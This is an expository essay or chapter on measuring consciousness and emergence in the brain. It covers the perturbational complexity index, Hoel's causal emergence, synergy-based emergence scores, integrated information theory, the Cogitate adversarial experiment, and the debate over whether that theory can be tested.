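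In 2010, Max Kelz's laboratory reported that mice lost consciousness at a higher concentration of anaesthetic than the one at which they woke, an effect called hysteresis. Results in humans are less consistent. Hysteresis would not indicate a new basic property, as the equation shows, but a pharmacologist would have to check that the drug had reached the same concentration in the brain both times.

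A person who doesn't respond may still be conscious. In 2017 Robert Sanders and colleagues reported on 260 anaesthetised patients. A cuff around one forearm kept out the muscle relaxant that paralysed the rest of the body. After doctors had inserted a breathing tube, 12 patients (4.6%) squeezed a hand when asked. Researchers who define unconsciousness as a lack of response will therefore sometimes misjudge the dose at which patients lose consciousness.

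### The perturbational complexity index

The best-known attempt to avoid relying on behaviour is the perturbational complexity index. Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues introduced it in 2013, drawing on integrated information theory. It is based on how the cortex responds to a knock:

1. A magnetic coil held against the head delivers a pulse to a small area of cortex, and researchers repeat this a few hundred times.
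2. About 60 electrodes on the scalp record the average response over the next 300 milliseconds.
3. A computer estimates which areas of cortex produced the response, and writes a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment. It enters 1 where the response is statistically significant and 0 elsewhere.
4. A compression program of the kind that shrinks computer files counts the distinct patterns needed to rebuild the table.

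If c is the number of patterns, L the number of entries in the table, and H a measure of how evenly the entries divide into zeros and ones, then

index = c × log₂L / (L × H)

A response that stays near the coil gives a low value. So does one that spreads everywhere as the same simple wave, because its table compresses well. A high value requires areas that influence one another but respond differently. Casali and colleagues tested 32 healthy people and 20 patients with brain injuries.

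| State | Range of the index |
|---|---|
| Healthy people awake | 0.44–0.67 |
| Healthy people in deep sleep or under midazolam, xenon or propofol | 0.12–0.31 |
| Brain-injured patients in a minimally conscious state | 0.32–0.49 |

Silvia Casarotto and colleagues (2016) set the cut-off at 0.31, using 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. It classified all 150 correctly, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the cut-off came from the same people. They then applied it to patients with severe brain injuries. Of 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, who show slight but definite signs of awareness, 36 (95%) scored above the cut-off. So did 9 of 43 patients diagnosed as vegetative. The test may have misclassified these nine, or they may have had experiences they could not express, and there was no independent way to find out.

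Simone Sarasso and colleagues (2015) gave propofol, xenon or ketamine to 18 volunteers, six for each drug, until they stopped responding. They then measured the perturbational complexity index, which is based on the complexity of the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse. The index was low with propofol and xenon, and the volunteers who received those drugs reported no experiences after waking. With ketamine it stayed about as high as when the volunteers were awake, and they later described vivid dreams. The index therefore separated the volunteers who reported experiences from those who did not, although all 18 had looked equally unresponsive.

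The healthy volunteers were either fully awake or deeply unconscious, which may explain the gap in the table between 0.31 and 0.44. Minimally conscious patients fill much of that gap, so it does not establish a sharp boundary between unconscious and conscious brains.

The index is a good indicator of consciousness, but emergentists and structure-fixed theorists can both accept that. In 2018 Mattia D'Andola and colleagues applied a version of it to slices of ferret cortex. The index was low while the slices produced slow waves like those of deep sleep, and rose when the researchers added drugs that stopped the waves. The slices presumably felt nothing, which suggests that ordinary neural activity can raise the index without any experience.

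### Recognising the same brain state

Observing two identical brain states with different experiences would count against both the structure-fixed view and the usual forms of strong emergence. Only O'Connor and Wong's version of strong emergence allows for this.

In the attentional blink, the same word on the same screen is visible on one trial and invisible on the next, but brain activity differs too. Sergent and Dehaene, with Sylvain Baillet, found in 2005 that the electrical responses to seen and unseen words were alike at first and diverged after about a quarter of a second. Brain recordings also differed between the blind volunteers who saw lights and those who did not.

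With present instruments, failing to find a difference would be weak evidence that there is none. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so 60 scalp electrodes provide about one for every 270 million. Many brain scans measure blood oxygen in blocks of tissue three millimetres across. Each block contains several hundred thousand neurons, and two entirely different sets of them could be active while the blood oxygen stayed the same. Recordings from single cells are far more precise but cover only thousands of neurons at once. No method records the strength of every synapse in a living human brain, and synapses change from one moment to the next.

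Suppose that every difference in experience comes with a neural difference, and that a scan would miss it 70% of the time. If there were no neural difference, the scan would find none almost every time. Finding no difference would therefore multiply the odds on O'Connor and Wong's version, against the usual ones, by at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Many such results from the same kind of scanner would not add much.

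Researchers could also ask whether a person's earlier experiences help predict her present one, after accounting for everything they have measured about her present brain. O'Connor and Wong's version of strong emergence implies that earlier experiences sometimes would. Ordinary neuroscience implies the same whenever the measurements are incomplete, because past experiences leave traces in synapses that nobody has recorded.

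## Statistical measures of emergence in brain recordings

Some neuroscientists now calculate "emergence" as a number from brain recordings, and several have found that the number falls when people lose consciousness. Most of these calculations compare two descriptions of the same system, such as a detailed one and a coarse one. A high score then means only that one description does better than the other by some standard, which does not by itself establish strong emergence.

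### Effective information

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, proposed comparing descriptions by a quantity called effective information. To find it, one puts a system into each of its possible states equally often and observes which state comes next. Then

effective information = uncertainty about the next state − uncertainty that remains when one knows the starting state

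Uncertainty is measured in bits. If *n* outcomes are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂*n* bits, so a coin toss has one bit.

*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) gives an example of a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, the system moves at random to state 1, 2 or 3. If it is in state 4, it stays there.

1. Each starting state has a probability of 1/4. The next state is then also equally likely to be any of the four, so the uncertainty about it is log₂4 = 2 bits.
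2. Someone who knows that the system started in state 1, 2 or 3 still has log₂3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty, and someone who knows that it started in state 4 has none. The average is 3/4 × 1.585 = 1.19 bits.
3. The effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

We can group states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state A and call state 4 B. Each then always leads to itself. If A and B each have a probability of 1/2 at the start, the uncertainty about the next state is 1 bit, and knowing the starting state removes all of it. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, 0.19 bits more than with the four separate states. Hoel calls this gain "causal emergence".

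The coarse description scores higher because it leaves out distinctions that make no difference to what happens next. Hoel compares the coarse description to a code for sending messages over a noisy line. Using the four states to send four different messages would often fail, because the receiver could not tell states 1, 2 and 3 apart after one step, but using only A and B would send one bit per step without errors. A coarser description can also score higher when the system has no randomness. Hoel describes six logic gates that follow their rules exactly and have 2.43 bits of effective information, while a coarser description of them has 3 bits because many states of the gates lead to the same next state.

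The rules for the four states already determine what A and B do, so no new law is involved. Hoel accepts that the smallest scale of a system completely fixes every larger one. By the usual definitions, A and B are therefore weakly emergent. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), Comolatti and Hoel found similar gains with a dozen measures of causal strength from philosophy, statistics and psychology. This answers the objection that the effect is a quirk of one formula, but in all these cases the smaller scale still fixes the larger one.

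### How the choice of states affects the score

In Hoel's example, the extra 0.19 bits come entirely from how often one starts the system in state 4. In the four-state description it is the starting state a quarter of the time, and in the two-state description half the time. With the same starting probabilities in both descriptions, the scores are equal:

| How often the system starts in each state | Four states | Two states |
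|---|---|---|
| 1/4 in each of the four, so 3/4 in A and 1/4 in B | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6 in each of states 1, 2 and 3, and 1/2 in state 4 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee (2022) object that the equal probabilities are an artificial addition to the system under study, and that Hoel's method can merge states that have different effects. They compare the merged states to total cholesterol. If two kinds of cholesterol affect the heart differently, the effect of raising the total depends on the mixture, so "total cholesterol" is a misleading name for a cause.

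*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) revised the theory. The new score divides effective information by the maximum possible for the number of states, so it always lies between 0 and 1. The revised theory also measures what each scale adds, instead of picking a single best scale. In the four-state example, the detailed description scores 0.81/2 = 0.41. Merging two of the three random states raises the score to 0.58, and merging all three raises it to 1, so the three scales contribute 0.41, 0.17 and 0.42.

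Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, replies to the criticism about starting probabilities with a system that still shows a gain when both scales use the same ones. The four-state example does too. With 3/4 of the starts in A, both descriptions carry 0.81 bits, but the maximum is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two, so the scores are 0.41 and 0.81. This answers the objection as critics had stated it. But the gain now comes from dividing the same 0.81 bits by a smaller maximum, and knowing only the group allows no better prediction than knowing the exact state.

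The philosopher Joe Dewhurst accepts that the measure identifies useful descriptions but denies that it finds new causal powers. In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, Dewhurst (2020) points out that nobody can change a system's large-scale state without also changing its small-scale state. When the score rises, he argues, "nothing has changed other than our way of describing the system". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reacted similarly to a related essay by Hoel. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, Aaronson repeats his earlier remark that he could hardly find anything in Hoel's essay that the most orthodox reductionist would dispute.

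Hoel told a reader of his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, that causal emergence is "neither strong nor weak emergence", because large-scale causes really are stronger even though the small scale determines them. Whether they are stronger depends on what counts as a cause. Hoel has a good case if a cause is whatever lets people bring about an effect reliably. But A and B do not make matter behave differently from what the laws governing its parts imply. Hoel does not claim that they do, and mentions that the theory is compatible with Broad's idea of new laws at higher levels.

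For brains, choosing the states is also a practical problem, because nobody has a list of a brain's states or the probabilities of moving between them. *Causal Emergence of Consciousness through Learned Multiscale Neural Dynamics in Mice* (Wang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) used machine learning to find suitable large-scale states in recordings from mice. The results of such studies depend partly on what the program is designed to find.

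### What parts predict separately and together

A second approach uses ordinary recordings, so no experimenter has to set the system's state. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, look for features of the whole that predict something no single part predicts. They call information "synergistic" if it is available only from several parts together. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Greater than the parts*, give the example of vision, where either eye alone can provide information about colour but some information about depth requires both.

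Rosas and colleagues' simplest example is a row of cells, each on or off at random. At every step the cells change at random, except that the row is likely to keep its parity (whether the number of cells that are on is even or odd). If it does so 90% of the time, someone who knows the present parity can predict the next one correctly 90% of the time. Someone who knows the state of only one cell can only guess, because the other cells are as likely to make the total even as odd. They say that the parity is "causally decoupled" from the cells. In another example, the parity determines the next state of the first cell, which they call "downward causation".

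Strong emergentists use the same phrase for something quite different. An engineer could build the second system from a few logic gates, and knowing the parity allows better prediction than knowing any single cell, but no better than knowing every cell. In Carroll and Parola's classification this is weak emergence, because the parts determine everything. Rosas and colleagues state that their theory concerns prediction, not explanation, and is unrelated to strong emergence in Chalmers's sense.

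Since calculating synergy exactly is very hard for a large system, they also provide a simpler test. If I(x; y) is the information that x gives about y, the score is

I(feature now; feature later) − the sum of I(part now; feature later) over all the parts

A positive score means the feature is emergent by their definition. A negative score is inconclusive, because the sum counts information shared by several parts more than once. In the example above, the parity scores 0.53 bits, since no single cell gives any information about the next parity.

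Rosas and colleagues applied the test to recordings from 64 electrodes on the surface of a macaque's brain, made while the monkey reached for things. They trained a program to estimate the position of the monkey's wrist from all 64 signals, and used that estimate as the feature. The score was about 1.28 bits for a prediction 8 milliseconds ahead, and it stayed positive for predictions up to about 0.2 seconds ahead.

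However, the score can be positive even if the parts do not interact. For example, 64 thermometers could be in 64 separate houses, none of which affects another. Each reading drifts slowly and has a correlation of 0.99 with the same thermometer's next reading. If the readings are normally distributed, the average of all 64 gives 2.83 bits of information about the next average. Each thermometer alone gives about 0.011 bits about the next average, or 0.71 bits across all 64. Subtracting this total leaves a score of 2.1 bits for the average temperature. The wrist estimate also combines many signals and probably changes little in 8 milliseconds, so part of its score may arise in the same trivial way.

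The result also depends on what one counts as a part. When two coins are tossed, neither coin alone gives any information about whether they match, so the information is entirely synergistic. But one could also describe the toss by whether the coins match and how the first one landed. Whether they match is then one of the parts, which gives all the information alone, so the synergy is gone. Mediano and colleagues consider this reasonable, since a theory about wholes and parts should depend on what the parts are. That is fair, but it means that a brain divided into 100 areas may score quite differently from the same brain divided into neurons, whereas a new law of nature could hardly depend on how a researcher divides up the brain.

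### Emergence scores in unconscious people

Studies of human brains usually calculate synergy from scans that measure blood oxygen. Sensory and motor areas mostly carry information that other areas also carry, while areas that combine many kinds of information have more synergy. According to Mediano and colleagues, synergy makes up a larger share of the information in human brains than in macaque brains.

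*A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2024) divides the synergy-rich areas into "gateways", which collect information from the rest of the brain, and "broadcasters", which send it back out. In scans of 15 healthy volunteers before, during and after anaesthesia, the brain integrated less information while the volunteers were unconscious, and most of the reduction was in the gateways. The same pattern appeared in people who were unconscious because of brain injuries. An earlier study, *Reduced emergent character of neural dynamics in patients with a disrupted connectome* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2023), found lower emergence scores in patients with severe brain injuries and traced the reduction to damaged connections.

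Finding the same pattern in anaesthesia and brain injury makes a side effect of the drug a less likely explanation. But the calculations compare two brain areas at a time, each containing millions of neurons, so they could not show whether any neuron departed from its ordinary laws. The 2023 study suggests that damaged wiring explains the lower scores. That would fit ordinary neuroscience well, but strong emergentists would expect it too, since they also think a brain must be suitably connected to produce experience.

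Another measure, *dynamical independence*, gives nearly the opposite result. It identifies large-scale patterns whose future can be predicted from their own past, without information about their parts. *Dynamical independence reveals anaesthetic specific fragmentation of emergent structure in neural dynamics* (2025) applied it to scalp recordings of people under propofol, xenon or ketamine. Emergence was higher under propofol and xenon, which abolish reports of experience, though the patterns were unstable. It was lower under ketamine, which leaves people with vivid, dreamlike experiences. The paper warns against treating emergence as a measure of how conscious someone is.

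The two kinds of study calculate different things, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but they do show that no single quantity called "emergence" rises and falls with consciousness. Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2021) had already argued in *What it is like to be a bit* that integrated information is a mixture of several kinds of information, only some of which make consciousness emergent in their sense.

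### A different meaning of "strong"

In 2019 Federico Turkheimer and colleagues criticised theories of the brain that rely on strong emergence. According to Discover, they call a system strongly emergent if its behaviour arises from interactions between its layers and nobody can derive that behaviour by analysing the parts and their rules. This is close to philosophers' definition. But one of the paper's main examples is the free energy principle, a theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects wrong predictions. The researchers count it as strongly emergent partly because its rules are largely independent of biological detail, and because prior knowledge shapes perception from the top down.

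The writer at *Discover* suspects that by "strong emergence" they mean strong top-down influence, and this seems right. In the free energy principle, "top-down" signals travel from later brain areas to earlier ones along ordinary nerve fibres. Models treat them like signals going the other way, and they require no further basic law.

Turkheimer and colleagues also object that if the whole cannot be reduced to its parts, "no change in its components can have a predictable effect on the whole". This does not follow, because Broad's trans-ordinal laws, for example, would allow prediction once somebody had observed them. They prefer models that build up from small groups of neurons to behaviour. Such models may well be better science, but a strong emergentist could use them too.

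### Does integrated information theory involve strong emergence?

The other theory that Turkheimer and colleagues call strongly emergent is integrated information theory. It resembles strong emergence more closely because it gives the whole a causal power of its own. To calculate this power, one works out how much a system's present state constrains its own past and future, then how much of that constraint is lost when the system is cut in two at its weakest point. The loss is the integrated information, written Φ. If several overlapping groups of neurons have some, only the group with the most is conscious, according to the theory. The same holds for scales of space and time, so experience may belong to groups of neurons over tenths of a second instead of single neurons over milliseconds.

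Tononi and his colleagues usually describe an experience as identical to a system's structure of causes and effects, which makes theirs a structure-fixed view. They also reject the assumption that neurons do all the causing. In 2021 Matteo Grasso, Tononi and others argued that someone could predict the firing of every neuron in a simple organism and still not know what caused what. In 2022 Tononi and colleagues went further and argued that only conscious wholes exist in their own right, so a person, not her neurons, causes her actions.

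Some philosophers therefore read the theory as a kind of emergentism. Niccolò Negro proposed such a version in 2022, partly because it seemed to answer the objection that the parts had the new powers all along. But Φ is calculated from a table of how each unit responds to the others, so an ideal reasoner who knew the table could deduce the whole's causal power, just as in Hoel's examples. On the emergentist reading, though, no one could deduce that having this power feels like anything. The theory then amounts to a psychophysical law, and the experience does not change how any neuron fires unless something else is added, such as the collapse that Chalmers and McQueen describe.

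### Neurons that are silent and neurons that are disabled

Integrated information theory predicts that a silent neuron contributes to experience if it is able to fire, but not if it is unable to. The theory makes this prediction because Φ depends on what neurons could do as well as on what they are doing. Most other theories reject it.

Suppose two units copy each other at every step. If both are off, both stay off. Switching either one on would turn the other on at the next step, so each makes a difference to the other, and the pair has integrated information. Now suppose someone jams the first unit so that it is always off. Both units still stay off at every step, but switching on the second would no longer affect the first, so the pair has no integrated information. The activity is the same in both cases, but integrated information theory implies that the experience is different.

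When someone looks at a grey picture, her colour cells are silent or nearly so. According to integrated information theory, their silence helps make the picture look grey because they could have responded to a colour. If a drug or a beam of light disabled them, the theory predicts that the picture would no longer look grey in the same way, even if no other neuron fired differently. Tononi and Koch have suggested that a cortex in which almost every neuron was silent but ready to fire could support an experience without any particular content.

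Researchers would find it hard to confirm this by asking her. Suppose they disabled the colour cells only while the picture was visible, and re-enabled them before asking how it had looked. If the cells would have been silent anyway, every other neuron should fire as it otherwise would, including those that store the memory and control speech. She would give the same answer whether or not her experience had changed. This is an example of the problem Kleiner and Hoel described.

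If her answer did change, researchers would first need to consider ordinary causes. Real neurons are seldom completely silent, so disabling them would remove some stray impulses that other cells normally receive. The method might also affect neighbouring cells. If researchers could exclude all such causes, they would have found an influence on her speech that no neuron's firing explained, which is what interactive strong emergence predicts. The equations of integrated information theory give no reason to expect such an influence, so failing to find it would not count against that theory. The INTREPID collaboration set out partly to test the theory's prediction about silent neurons.

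### The Cogitate experiment

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published in *Nature* the largest test so far of integrated information theory against a rival, global neuronal workspace theory. The rival theory holds that a person becomes conscious of something when a network that includes the frontal lobes makes it available to the rest of the brain. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment and agreed beforehand on what each predicted, while researchers who favoured neither collected the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Researchers recorded their brain activity with a brain scanner, magnetic recordings or, in epilepsy patients, electrodes in the brain.

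| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers decode what a person sees? | At the back of the cortex, with the frontal lobes adding nothing | In the frontal lobes too | Both regions, but the frontal lobes lacked some details, such as which way a face was turned |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture | A burst when the picture appears and another when it vanishes | Activity at the back lasted as long as the picture; the second frontal burst was mostly missing |
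| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Frontal and visual areas, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back; some brief synchrony between frontal and visual areas |

The results counted against both theories. The missing synchrony is the more serious failure for integrated information theory, which ties experience to how brain areas influence one another. Doctors had placed the epilepsy patients' electrodes according to medical need, so the researchers might have missed synchrony elsewhere, but the theory's supporters had accepted the test in advance.

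The experiment gives no evidence for or against strong emergence. Its predictions are about where and when neurons are active, and both a physicalist and a follower of Broad could accept any of the results.

### The dispute over whether the theory is testable

In September 2023, after the consortium had announced its first results, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that news reports had presented the theory as leading and well tested, although the experiments had not tested its central claims. They also objected to what the theory implies. Aaronson had pointed out in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates, doing nothing useful, would have more integrated information than a human brain. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious.

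The critics are right that the Cogitate predictions do not follow from the formula for Φ alone. Tononi's group expects the back of the cortex to have the highest Φ because its neurons connect in a dense grid, but nobody has calculated Φ for any brain. An exact calculation has to consider every group of units, and even the roundworm's 302 neurons form about 8 × 10⁹⁰ groups, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A supporter can therefore blame a failed prediction on the assumption about anatomy and keep the formula.

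"Pseudoscience" is still too strong. The theory inspired the perturbational complexity index, which helps doctors assess unresponsive patients, although the index could work well even if the theory were false. Its supporters also publicly agreed to a test, part of which the theory failed, and pseudoscientists don't usually agree to such tests. The unfolding argument is a more precise criticism, since it concerns the theory's central claim that a network's internal connections matter even when its outputs stay the same. Better approximations of Φ would make it possible to test whether the formula identifies the right parts of the brain in people who can report what they see, but not whether it is right about a grid of logic gates, which cannot report anything.
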